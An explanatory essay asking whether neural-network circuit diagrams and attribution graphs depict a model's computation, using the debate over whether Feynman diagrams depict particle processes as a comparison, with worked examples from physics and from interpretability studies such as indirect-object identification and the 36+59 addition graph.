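# Do Circuit Diagrams of Neural Networks Show the Computation? A Comparison with the Debate over Feynman Diagrams

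## What a Feynman diagram is, and what it means for a figure to depict something

A Feynman diagram is a drawing of lines and junctions that physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to scatter off one another or turn into other particles. Richard Feynman introduced the diagrams in 1948, and they became the usual way of setting up calculations in quantum field theory, the theory behind modern particle physics. They look like pictures of events in which particles come in from one side, meet, exchange something and leave on the other. Physicists have disagreed from the start about whether the diagrams really depict such events, and philosophers later joined the debate.

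Circuit diagrams in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, are similarly ambiguous. Their boxes and arrows trace a network's answer back through its parts. The question here is whether such a diagram shows the computation the network carries out or only helps people to calculate and to form good hypotheses about that computation. The older dispute about Feynman diagrams serves as the test case. One large difference is that a researcher can read every number inside a network as it runs, whereas nobody can watch the inside of a particle collision. There is also no extended published comparison of the two debates, so any lesson carried over from physics to networks is an argument by analogy, which interpretability researchers have not endorsed.

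### Scattering experiments and amplitudes

Passon (2019) points out in *On the interpretation of Feynman diagrams* that most of what physicists know about elementary particles comes from scattering experiments. Experimenters prepare particles in a known state, let them collide, and record what comes out. Passon calls the region in between the "bubble of ignorance". Experimenters repeat the collision many times to find how often each outcome occurs, and they usually report this frequency as a cross-section, an effective target area that grows with the probability of the outcome.

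To find that probability, one first calculates an amplitude, a complex number that can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. The University of Washington's *First principles of quantum mechanics* summarizes the rules for amplitudes. The probability of an event is the squared length of its amplitude. If the event can happen in several ways, one adds their amplitudes and squares the length of the sum. But if the experiment can determine which way the event happened, one squares the length of each amplitude separately and adds the resulting probabilities.

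The order of adding and squaring matters. Suppose an event can happen in two ways, each with an amplitude of 0.1. The amplitudes add to 0.2, and squaring that gives a probability of 0.04. Squaring each amplitude first and then adding would give only 0.02. If the second amplitude is −0.1 instead, the sum is zero and the event never happens, although either way alone would give it a probability of 0.01. Physicists call this interference. The surplus in the first case and the shortfall in the second come from the two contributions together, and there is no obvious way to divide them between the two.

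### Why there is a series, and what one diagram stands for

For realistic theories physicists can rarely calculate the amplitude exactly. Weingarten (2025), in *Understanding Particle Interactions with Feynman Diagrams*, traces the difficulty to the interaction between the particles, which makes the equations of motion non-linear. The usual way round it is to start from particles that ignore one another, a case that physicists can solve, and to treat the interaction as a small correction. The size of the correction depends on a number g, the coupling constant. The amplitude S then becomes a sum of terms in rising powers of g, called a perturbation series:

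S ≈ S₀ + g S₁ + g² S₂ + g³ S₃ + …

The probability is proportional to the square of this entire sum. In quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, the coupling constant is the charge of the electron, and its square divided by the customary 4π is about 1/137. Later terms therefore tend to be much smaller than earlier ones, and the first few often give an excellent approximation.

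Each term in turn breaks up into pieces, and a Feynman diagram stands for one piece. Weinzierl (2025) defines the diagrams as pictorial representations of individual terms in the perturbative expansion of a quantity. The *Introductory Lectures on Quantum Field Theory* call a diagram "just a way to encode a particular Wick contraction". A Wick contraction is a way of grouping the symbols in a formula into pairs, and each pair becomes a line in the diagram. As Weingarten recounts it, Feynman proposed drawing every diagram that the rules allow, then translating each one into mathematics. This turned out to be far easier than working out the formula first and drawing the diagrams afterwards.

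### A worked case: an electron and a positron become a muon pair

In a standard first exercise, an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, collide and produce a muon and an antimuon. Muons are heavier relatives of electrons. *Introduction to Collider Physics* (2010) calls this reaction the "hello world" example of its subject.

One first draws a line for each of the four particles that enter or leave, then attaches these external lines to vertices, the points where lines meet. In quantum electrodynamics, exactly three lines meet at every vertex: one photon line, usually wavy, and two charged-particle lines. An electron line cannot turn into a muon line, so the electron and positron lines join at one vertex, the muon and antimuon lines join at another, and an internal photon line connects the two. This is the only possible drawing with two vertices, and a single vertex would leave its photon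 line unattached at one end. One then adds arrows, reversed for the antiparticles, and writes each particle's energy and momentum beside its line. At every vertex, the energy and momentum flowing in must equal the energy and momentum flowing out.

The Feynman rules translate a diagram into mathematics, with one factor for each kind of line and vertex. *Feynman Diagrams for Beginners* (2016) works through the muon case with the following factors.

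| Part of the drawing | Factor |
|---|---|
| Incoming electron | u(p₁) |
| Incoming positron | v̄(p₂) |
| Each of the two vertices | i e γ |
| Internal photon line | −i g / (p₁ + p₂)² |
| Outgoing muon | ū(p₃) |
| Outgoing antimuon | v(p₄) |

The u's and v's are spinors, short columns or rows of numbers that encode the momentum and spin of a particle. The letter e is the electron's charge and γ stands for a set of fixed matrices. The g in the photon factor is a matrix that keeps track of the directions of space and time, and has nothing to do with the coupling constant. Multiplying the factors gives the amplitude, apart from a conventional −i:

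M = e² / (p₁ + p₂)² × [ū(p₃) γ v(p₄)] [v̄(p₂) γ u(p₁)]

What remains is algebra. One squares M and deals with the spins, which most experiments neither prepare nor measure. That means averaging over the four spin combinations that can go in and summing over the four that can come out. Here one adds probabilities and not amplitudes, since different final spins are different outcomes. At energies high enough for the masses to be negligible, the cross-section per unit of solid angle is

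α² (1 + cos²θ) / (16 E²)

where α is e²/4π, E is the energy of each beam, and θ is the angle between the incoming electron and the outgoing muon. The formula contains a prediction that experimenters can check by counting: muons should come out along the beam direction twice as often as at right angles to it. *Feynman Diagrams for Beginners* remarks that this angular shape is the real test of the theory. The factor α² is obvious from the two vertices, and the 1/E² follows from the units alone.

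The energy, momentum and mass of an observable particle satisfy E² = p²c² + m²c⁴. A photon has no mass, so its energy must equal its momentum times the speed of light. When the two beams meet head-on with equal energy, their momenta cancel. Conservation of energy and momentum at the vertex then gives the wavy line in the middle twice the energy of each incoming particle and no momentum. No photon that a detector could register has that combination. Physicists say that the line is "off shell" and that it stands for a virtual photon. In the calculation, "virtual photon" is a name for the fourth factor in the table. Much of the dispute is about whether it names anything else.

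Much of the drawing has no mathematical counterpart. Time conventionally runs from left to right, but some physicists draw it running upwards. Lengths and angles carry no information, and two drawings count as the same diagram if one can bend the first into the second while holding the outer ends fixed. The amplitude above contains momenta but no positions, so it doesn't specify where or when either vertex occurs. When physicists use the version of the rules with positions, they add up the contributions from vertices at every point of space and time.

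The muon case is also unusually simple because it has only one diagram, with no others to add to it. A more accurate calculation requires more diagrams, and the next ones contain closed loops. The momentum around a loop is undetermined, so the person doing the calculation has to integrate over all its values. The number of diagrams grows quickly with the number of loops. For electron-positron scattering, the computer program qgraf lists 2 diagrams without loops, 18 with one loop and 31,860 with four. It outputs them as lists of connected labels, and nobody needs to look at most of them.

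A process can have more than one diagram even at lowest order. In the full Standard Model of particle physics, the muon reaction has two lowest-order diagrams, as the *Introduction to Collider Physics* notes. The second has a Z boson, a heavy relative of the photon, in the photon's place. The annihilation of an electron and a positron into light also has two, and *On Calculation of Amplitudes in Quantum Electrodynamics* (2012) gives the rule to add their amplitudes and then square the sum. Sometimes the rules also put a minus sign between two diagrams. The sign affects the answer, but a viewer who took the drawings for snapshots of two possible events would find nothing in either one that corresponds to it.

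### The same drawings where nothing happens

Feynman diagrams can arise in problems that involve no particles, and seeing this takes only a little probability theory. One such problem is to calculate the average value of exp(−g x⁴), where g is a small positive number and x is drawn at random from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

Since x⁴ is never negative, the quantity always lies between 0 and 1, and so must its average. To approximate it, expand the exponential:

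exp(−g x⁴) = 1 − g x⁴ + g² x⁸/2 − g³ x¹²/6 + …

The averages of x⁴, x⁸ and x¹² under the bell curve are 3, 105 and 10,395. Putting them in gives the series

1 − 3g + 52.5g² − 1732.5g³ + …

For a standard normal variable, the average of x²ⁿ is the number of ways to sort 2n objects into pairs, (2n)!/(n! 2ⁿ). The *Lectures on Quantum Field Theory* take this observation as the origin of Feynman diagrams in the simplest setting. A dot with four loose line ends, a, b, c and d, represents the factor x⁴. One can join a to b and c to d, a to c and b to d, or a to d and b to c. These three pairings give the 3 in the series, and each produces the same picture, a dot with two loops, like a figure of eight.

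At second order there are two dots and eight loose ends, which can be paired in 105 ways. These pairings give three shapes. In 9, each dot is joined only to itself, so the picture is two separate figures of eight. In 72, two lines run between the dots and each dot also has a loop of its own. In the other 24, all four lines run from one dot to the other. The exponential supplies a factor of one half, so the coefficient is 52.5. One could also find it without doing any integral, by starting from the three drawings and counting the pairings for each.

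This is the method of the muon calculation on a very small scale. Weinzierl introduces the subject with a version of the problem that has many variables, which resembles the muon calculation more closely. Each line contributes a factor that depends on which two variables it connects, each vertex contributes a factor of the coupling, and one divides by a number that reflects the symmetry of the drawing. The quadratic part of the exponent determines the factor for a line, and the quartic part determines the factor for a vertex. In quantum field theory, the terms for free particles and for interactions play these two roles. *Physics of the Analytic S-Matrix* (2023) describes the toy problem as a field theory in zero space-time dimensions, with a field that has a value at only one point. The problem is an ordinary integral, with no space for anything to travel through and no time in which anything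 could happen.

The toy series also resembles the larger ones in that it never converges. At g = 0.01 the true average is 0.97405, and the series behaves as follows.

| Order | Term | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03000 | 0.97000 |
| 2 | +0.00525 | 0.97525 |
| 3 | −0.00173 | 0.97352 |
| 6 | +0.00044 | 0.97426 |
| 7 | −0.00042 | 0.97383 |
| 8 | +0.00048 | 0.97431 |
| 20 | +3.28 | 3.45 |

The terms shrink up to the seventh order and then grow without limit, because the number of pairings eventually grows faster than the powers of g shrink, however small g is. Stopping near the smallest term gives an error of about two parts in ten thousand, but continuing to the twentieth order gives 3.45 for an average that cannot exceed 1.

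Mariño (2012), in *Lectures on non-perturbative effects in large N gauge theories*, treats the same integral with a slightly different convention for g. In the convention used here, he estimates that the best place to stop is near order 1/(16g), which is 6.25 in the example. A stronger coupling leaves fewer usable terms, and even stopping at the best place leaves an error that adding more terms cannot remove. Such series are called asymptotic, and most of the series that physicists obtain in quantum field theory are of this kind. So the complete set of diagrams for a process does not add up to the amplitude without further mathematics, although the sum of the diagrams up to a well-chosen order can approximate it.

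Even the divergence depends on which part of the exponent one chooses to expand. In *A Convergent Kinetic-Term Perturbation Expansion for $\phi^4$ Theory*, Chen (2026) takes the same integral but keeps the quartic term intact and treats the quadratic term as the correction. The resulting series converges for every positive g, though it is less practical than the ordinary series when g is small. At g = 0.01, its first three terms are about 2.29, −3.86 and 7.15, and it needs about forty terms to match the accuracy that the ordinary series reaches in six. It is still a correct expansion of the same number, and it does not use the pairings or the figures of eight.

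The toy case shows that diagrams can have lines, vertices and a dictionary of factors, and give a good numerical answer, when there is no process to picture. The success of the diagrams in physics is therefore not enough to establish that particles move along the lines. The toy case doesn't show that the diagrams in physics picture nothing, though. In the muon diagram, the outer lines correspond to particles that detectors register, and the factor for a Z boson contains a mass that appears in experiments as a peak in the cross-section. The toy drawings have no such connection to experiment. Any argument that a physical diagram is a picture has to rest on experimental facts of this kind, because the diagram technique is the same with or without them.

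### Represent, depict, read literally, infer

So far this report has often used the word "picture" without defining it. Four terms help distinguish its possible meanings.

To *represent* something is to stand for it in a way that lets a user reason about it using the stand-in. A subway map represents a railway in this sense, since a passenger who sees two lines cross at a station on the map can conclude that it is possible to change trains there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) calls this "surrogative reasoning" and makes it a condition that any theory of scientific representation has to meet. The condition excludes some things that people might want to call representations, such as a salt shaker that someone declares to be Madagascar, because nobody will learn anything about Madagascar by examining the salt shaker.

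A representation in this sense does not have to be accurate. A ten-year-old subway map with a station missing still represents the railway, though it misrepresents part of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of J. J. Thomson's early model of the atom, which was wrong but was still a model of the atom. A representation does not have to resemble its object either, and the encyclopedia warns against the common idea that to represent a thing is to mirror or copy it.

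To *depict* is narrower than to represent. It means to represent by showing, so that the parts of the picture and their arrangement stand for the parts of the thing and their arrangement. In a portrait, one patch of paint stands for the sitter's nose, others stand for the eyes, and the position of the first patch between the others stands for the position of the nose in the face. Even a bad portrait depicts the sitter in this way. The sitter's name on the frame also stands for the sitter, but no part of the name stands for the nose. Weingarten relies on this difference between representing and depicting when she argues that Feynman diagrams represent particle processes. Her notion of representing requires only that the diagram stand in for the process, not that particular elements of the two match.

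A *literal reading* of a figure is a user's view that its lines, nodes and arrows each correspond to something that exists or happens in the target. Passon uses "literal" in nearly this sense, for the assumption that the elements of a diagram map onto something in the outside world, and he leaves open what kind of mapping is needed. The subway map shows why leaving this open is sensible. Its dots correspond to stations and its coloured segments to stretches of track, so a literal reading of the map is correct even though the distances are wrong and the real tracks curve. Defenders of a literal reading of Feynman diagrams can likewise admit that the lengths and angles mean nothing, but they must still hold that the internal lines correspond to something.

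An *inference tool*, finally, is a device that leads its user to correct results or useful hypotheses, whether or not its parts correspond to anything. Long division is an example. To share 952 apples among 7 people, one writes 1 and carries 2, writes 3 and carries 4, then writes 6, which gives 136. Carrying the 2 produces the number 25. That number would correspond to something real if the apples were packed in crates of a hundred and of ten, because opening the leftover crates of a hundred would leave 25 crates of ten to hand out. It need not correspond to anything if the seven people took one apple each in turn until the apples ran out. Each person gets 136 apples either way, and one cannot tell from the calculation which method was used. Calling something an inference tool therefore leaves open whether its parts correspond to anything, since its reliability does not settle that question.

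More than one of the four terms can apply to the same figure. The subway map represents the subway, can be read literally and is an excellent tool for inference. The unresolved disagreements are about which terms apply to a given figure. Someone who says that Feynman diagrams are "only" inference tools accepts that they work but denies that they depict anything.

### What the figure is about

Another ambiguity confuses even people who agree on these terms, because the same figure may be about several things. The muon diagram can illustrate four of them.

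A Feynman diagram may be read literally as a picture of a formula, the lowest-order term. This reading is correct, and algebra is enough to check it, because the six factors in the table correspond one for one to the parts of the drawing. Passon thinks the diagrams visualise only formulae, not physical processes. Freeman Dyson, who derived Feynman's rules from field theory, took a similar view earlier. He told students in 1951 that the graphs were "just diagrams drawn on the paper", though he reported that Feynman saw more in them.

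The drawing may instead be about the process itself, meaning whatever happens in the collision between the electron's arrival and the muon's departure. This is the most natural reading of the picture and the hardest to check. A correct cross-section is not enough, for the same reason that 136 apples each was not enough. We would need evidence that favours the sequence in the drawing over other sequences with the same outcome, and Weingarten, who defends the use of the diagrams as representations, holds that no experiment can provide it.

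A third possibility, between these two, is that the figure describes a stand-in model, an imagined and simplified system in which one electron and one positron meet, a single photon forms, and the photon becomes a muon pair. Everything in the drawing can be true of the model by construction. How far conclusions about the model carry over to real collisions is an open question, and the answer may differ from one conclusion to another. Similarly, engineers who test a small model of a ship's hull in a water tank need a separate argument to apply what they observe to the ship itself.

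Lastly, a figure may belong to a set that maps out a range of possible processes. Weingarten develops this option, taking the model to be the whole set of diagrams for a reaction together with the rules for drawing them. A single diagram shows one way the reaction could go and does not imply that it did go that way. We learn from such a set mainly what the rules permit and forbid. In quantum electrodynamics, for example, no matter how many vertices we add to the muon diagram, the incoming electron's line never continues as the outgoing muon's line. A student can see that this holds across the whole range by sketching diagrams, without computing any integrals. We can test this kind of reading by checking whether the rules allow something impossible or exclude something that occurs.

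If the analogy is sound, a circuit diagram of a neural network could be about any of the same four things: the arithmetic that the network's weights define, a simpler network trained to imitate the original, what happened inside the original when it processed one particular input, or the range of things the original might do with other inputs. Readers need to know how a figure was made to tell which of these it is about.

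## How circuit diagrams and attribution graphs of neural networks are made

Most recent circuit diagrams describe transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and there are two main kinds of diagram. In a component circuit, the nodes are large parts that the network's designers built in, and the arrows connect the parts that matter for one task. In an attribution graph, the nodes are much smaller units that researchers extract using a second network, and the graph covers a single prompt. Both kinds rely on the fact that each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running sum.

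### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes in a text and scores every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. It first looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token in the text. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often study, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (GPT-2 small has 12), and each layer calculates something from them and adds the result to them.

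*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layer 9's input therefore still includes what layer 2 added, unless a layer in between has subtracted it.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from one token to another. It has several heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. For each token, a head forms a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones, and adds it to the stream. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight, and the whole set of weights is its attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues point out that the calculation of this pattern is completely separable from the calculation of what the head copies, and attribution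 graphs make use of this.

The other part of the layer, the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), consists of neurons and works on each token's vector separately. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its input weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by this activation and adds it to the stream.

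After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives probabilities. A token whose logit is 3.56 higher than another's is about 35 times as probable, because e^3.56 is about 35.

Since the stream is a sum, one can calculate how strongly an early part of the network directly affects a much later one. Suppose the stream held only one number, an early neuron added 2 to it for every unit of activation, and a later neuron multiplied the stream by 3. Each unit of the early neuron's activation would then add 6 to the later neuron's input, however many layers lay between them. Elhage and colleagues call this product a virtual weight. In a real network the stream holds many numbers, so each neuron has a list of weights, and one multiplies the two lists entry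 by entry and adds up the products.

### Why researchers look for features

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less suitable as nodes in a detailed diagram. One likely reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. For instance, two neurons can represent three concepts if one neuron responds to A, the other responds to B, and both respond to C. Someone who looks only at the first neuron cannot tell A from C. This works as long as A and B rarely occur together, since that combination would look the same as C.

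In this example, C corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, the one in which both neurons are equally active, and not to any single neuron. Interpretability researchers call a neuron or a direction a "feature" when they treat it as one meaningful unit. To find features, they usually train a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network that has to reproduce the original's activity from a much larger set of units while keeping nearly all of them at zero. In *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source tool for drawing attribution graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) mention dictionaries with 32 or more units for every dimension of the activity they reproduce.

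Recent work weakens the case that neurons make bad nodes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how the model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "is" and "are" after subjects such as "the parents". A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the full model's preference almost perfectly, and circuits of learned features were not noticeably smaller. They attributed the poor results of earlier work partly to measuring the MLP's combined output. Circuits built from the neurons' separate activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from that output. Using learned features as nodes is therefore a choice, and a diagram of the same behaviour could use neurons instead.

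### Component circuits

A component circuit avoids the problem by using whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. Every component adds to the same stream, so any component can directly affect any later one, and the full graph has an arrow for each of these connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, counts about 32,000 arrows for GPT-2 small. The main task is to find the few that matter for a given behaviour.

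Researchers find circuits by intervening on a network's components. In ablation, they set a component's activity to zero or to its average. In patching, they replace it with the component's activity on another input. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe patching as three runs. The network first processes the original prompt, then a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information. In the third run, researchers repeat one of these runs with one component's activity taken from the other, and let the rest of the computation proceed as usual. Putting corrupted activity into the original run tests whether the behaviour needs the component, while putting original activity into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

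*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) became the standard example. It tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model ranks the right name (here, Mary) above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference between the two logits is 3.56.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced only its direct contribution to the logits with the value from a sentence with three unrelated names. A few heads mattered a lot. The helpful ones attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to, so they were called Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues then looked for earlier heads that affect where the Name Movers attend. Patching four of these made the Name Movers attend more to "John", which suggested that the four heads normally reduce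 attention to him. One step further back, they found heads that detect that "John" has already occurred. The finished diagram has 26 heads in seven classes, and its core is a simple procedure: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads outside the circuit, the logit difference stayed at 87% of its original value. They also reasoned from the diagram that if the model finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more wrong answers. An extra sentence about Mary raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, whereas with an extra sentence about John the rate was 0.4%. They concede that somebody could, with enough effort, have come up with these sentences without the circuit.

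Two of their findings show how much the diagram depends on the procedure. When they ablated all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. These backup heads do little copying in the intact network, and the researchers found them only by damaging it. The diagram also contains no MLPs, because Wang and colleagues decided to study attention heads and left the MLPs running. Ablating every MLP after the first made the model unable to do the task.

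Conmy and colleagues automated the search for arrows with an algorithm called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It starts with the full graph and works from the output towards the input. At each node, it tests the incoming arrows one at a time by replacing the value each carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, then measuring how far the network's output probabilities are from the original ones. If the replacement increases this distance by less than a set threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the arrow. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 arrows, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

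ACDC automates only the deletion of arrows. A researcher still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts, the corrupted prompts, the measure of success, the size of the nodes and the threshold, and these choices can determine the result. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did badly on both when it replaced activity with values from corrupted prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activity with zeros. In another case, the order in which it went through the arrows changed the result.

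### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs go down to the level of features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method that most later work follows. They developed it at the AI company Anthropic and applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

They begin by training a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that learns to predict what an MLP will put out from what goes in. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If x₃ is the stream at layer 3, the activations of the features at that layer are

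a₃ = f(E₃ x₃)

and the predicted output of the layer's MLP is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃ a₁ + D₂₃ a₂ + D₃₃ a₃

The matrix E₃ determines what the features respond to. The matrices D determine what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 add at layer 3. The function f sets everything below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the squared difference between ŷ and the MLP's real output, and penalises active features. The researchers choose the strength of this penalty and the number of features. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

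Letting features act across layers makes the graphs simpler. In a comparison on the 18-layer model, the average route from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 steps with a separate transcoder for each layer. Cross-layer transcoders also take more computing resources, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training them, still lists this among their main limitations. Ameisen and colleagues consider separate transcoders and even plain neurons workable alternatives. Transcoder features and neurons may differ less than it seems, since many of these features are "neurons in disguise", according to the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026).

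Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions gives the replacement model. It imitates the original only roughly, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study. At every token and layer, they add an error term, the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the numbers by which the network rescales its vectors, at their values on that prompt. The corrected version, which they call the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The match would be just as exact with a bad transcoder and large errors, so it is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

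Freezing makes the rest of the calculation easy. Between one feature and the next, everything that remains is multiplication and addition, so the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The weight of an arrow from a source s to a target t is

arrow weight = (activation of s) × (virtual weight from s to t)

The virtual weight here includes every route through the stream and the frozen attention heads that does not pass through another feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for Texas gets input from a feature for Dallas with activation 4 and virtual weight 0.5, and from a feature for US states with activation 3 and virtual weight 0.2. An error term adds −0.1. The arrows then have weights of 2.0, 0.6 and −0.1, which add up to a total input of 2.5. If that is above the Texas feature's threshold, the feature's activation is 2.5. In practice, researchers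 calculate the weights of all the arrows into a node with a single backward pass, the same method of calculating gradients that developers use to train networks.

The nodes of the finished graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the method does not explain what produces the errors. The graph omits inactive features, even if their inactivity was important.

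Freezing the attention patterns leaves a larger gap, because the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the attention head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Their graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" straight to the answer. The arrow is correct but explains very little, because it doesn't show why the model picked this word and not another.

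Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap a few months later. Attention scores, before the network turns them into weights, come from multiplying information at the attending token with information at the token it attends to. Each score can therefore be split into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. For the Sally prompt, one important feature on the first "Sally" stood for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed it from the calculation of the attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. To split scores this way, they had to replace transcoders with another kind of dictionary and give up the simple additive arrows through the MLPs.

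### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the arrows and rescale the ones entering each node so that they add up to 1. They arrange the results in a matrix A and calculate

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The entries of A give the influence of one node on another in one step, and those of A² give the influence in two steps. B adds up A, A² and the higher powers, so it covers routes of every length. This sum resembles the perturbation series of particle physics, but it always converges. The arrows only run forwards, so every route ends and the series has a finite number of terms.

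They then keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the arrows that account for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. They call the thresholds "arbitrary" and say they set them by hand to get graphs of a manageable size. For one prompt about an acronym, they report how the number of nodes changes with the threshold.

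| Share of influence kept | Nodes in the graph |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 |
| 0.7 | 27 |

Others prune features before the calculation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, keeps only the 7,500 most influential, partly because larger graphs do not fit in memory.

The boxes in published diagrams are usually supernodes, which are groups of features that a researcher has combined and labelled. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to the word in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merge them because only the word's initial D matters for this prompt and all three features have arrows to the same later nodes. They might keep the features separate on another prompt. They group features by the texts that activate them,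 by their effects on the output or by their connections, "depending on the facet which is important" for the claim they are making.

Grouping features by hand takes a researcher one to two hours per graph, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026). In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, they used a language model instead. By automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as human ones. In 97 of 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", it found a group for the unstated middle step, in this case Texas. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show structure that researchers already knew about. *ADAG* (2026), by Arora, Wu and colleagues, instead calculates groups from which input tokens each feature depends on and which outputs it promotes. Both methods still rely on human judgement, because Patel and colleagues wrote instructions on what makes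 a useful group, and Arora and colleagues set the number of groups by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, describes its diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". The researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

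They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test these on the original model. They typically reverse or suppress the features in one supernode and check whether the other supernodes and the output change as expected from the arrows. They settled the groups and labels before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the diagram to fit the results. But the tests also require choosing how strongly to change a feature and over which layers, and Ameisen and colleagues generally picked the range of layers with the largest effect.

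### A worked graph: 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it correctly completes with 95. Addition is a good test case because one can check exactly what each feature responds to. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid. A feature that responds whenever the second number ends in 9 appears as evenly spaced stripes, and one for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band.

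The graph has one path for the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Another path is for the sum's rough size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The two paths meet in features for a sum ending in 95, which promote the answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate off by less than 5 is enough to pick the right one. The graph also has a path of medium precision, which helps narrow down the size.

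The features for combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why some step of this kind has to be there. A feature's input is a sum, so the contributions of the two numbers simply add up. Let F(x, y) be the total for the numbers x and y. Then

F(1, 4) + F(2, 3) = F(1, 3) + F(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be above its threshold. At least one term on the right would then be above it too, and the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. So no feature can recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. The argument applies to ordinary neurons as well, which is a reason to expect an intermediate step in the original model and not only in the transcoder.

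Many people have memorised the same table, but the rest of the model's method differs from the one taught at school. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Their graph for this exchange showed the same features as before. Adding the ones matches the step for 6 plus 9, but the reply left out the estimate of rough size. Both methods give 95, so experiments are needed to show whether the graph is more accurate than the model's own account.

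In these experiments, Ameisen and colleagues reversed one supernode at a time by setting each of its features to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. One would get 98 by keeping the tens digit and working out the last digit from 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should leave 6 + 6 and produce 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt.

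The unexpected 91 contradicts the detailed explanation of how the damaged path arrives at its new digit, but not the graph as a whole. Both interventions changed the last digit and left the answer in the nineties, as one would expect if separate paths handle the last digit and the size. Reversing the rough-size features had the opposite effect, disrupting the size path and leaving the last-digit path alone. The graph was never a good basis for the detailed explanation, because its arrows describe activity on the intact prompt, and features that were inactive there may become active once a researcher reverses others.

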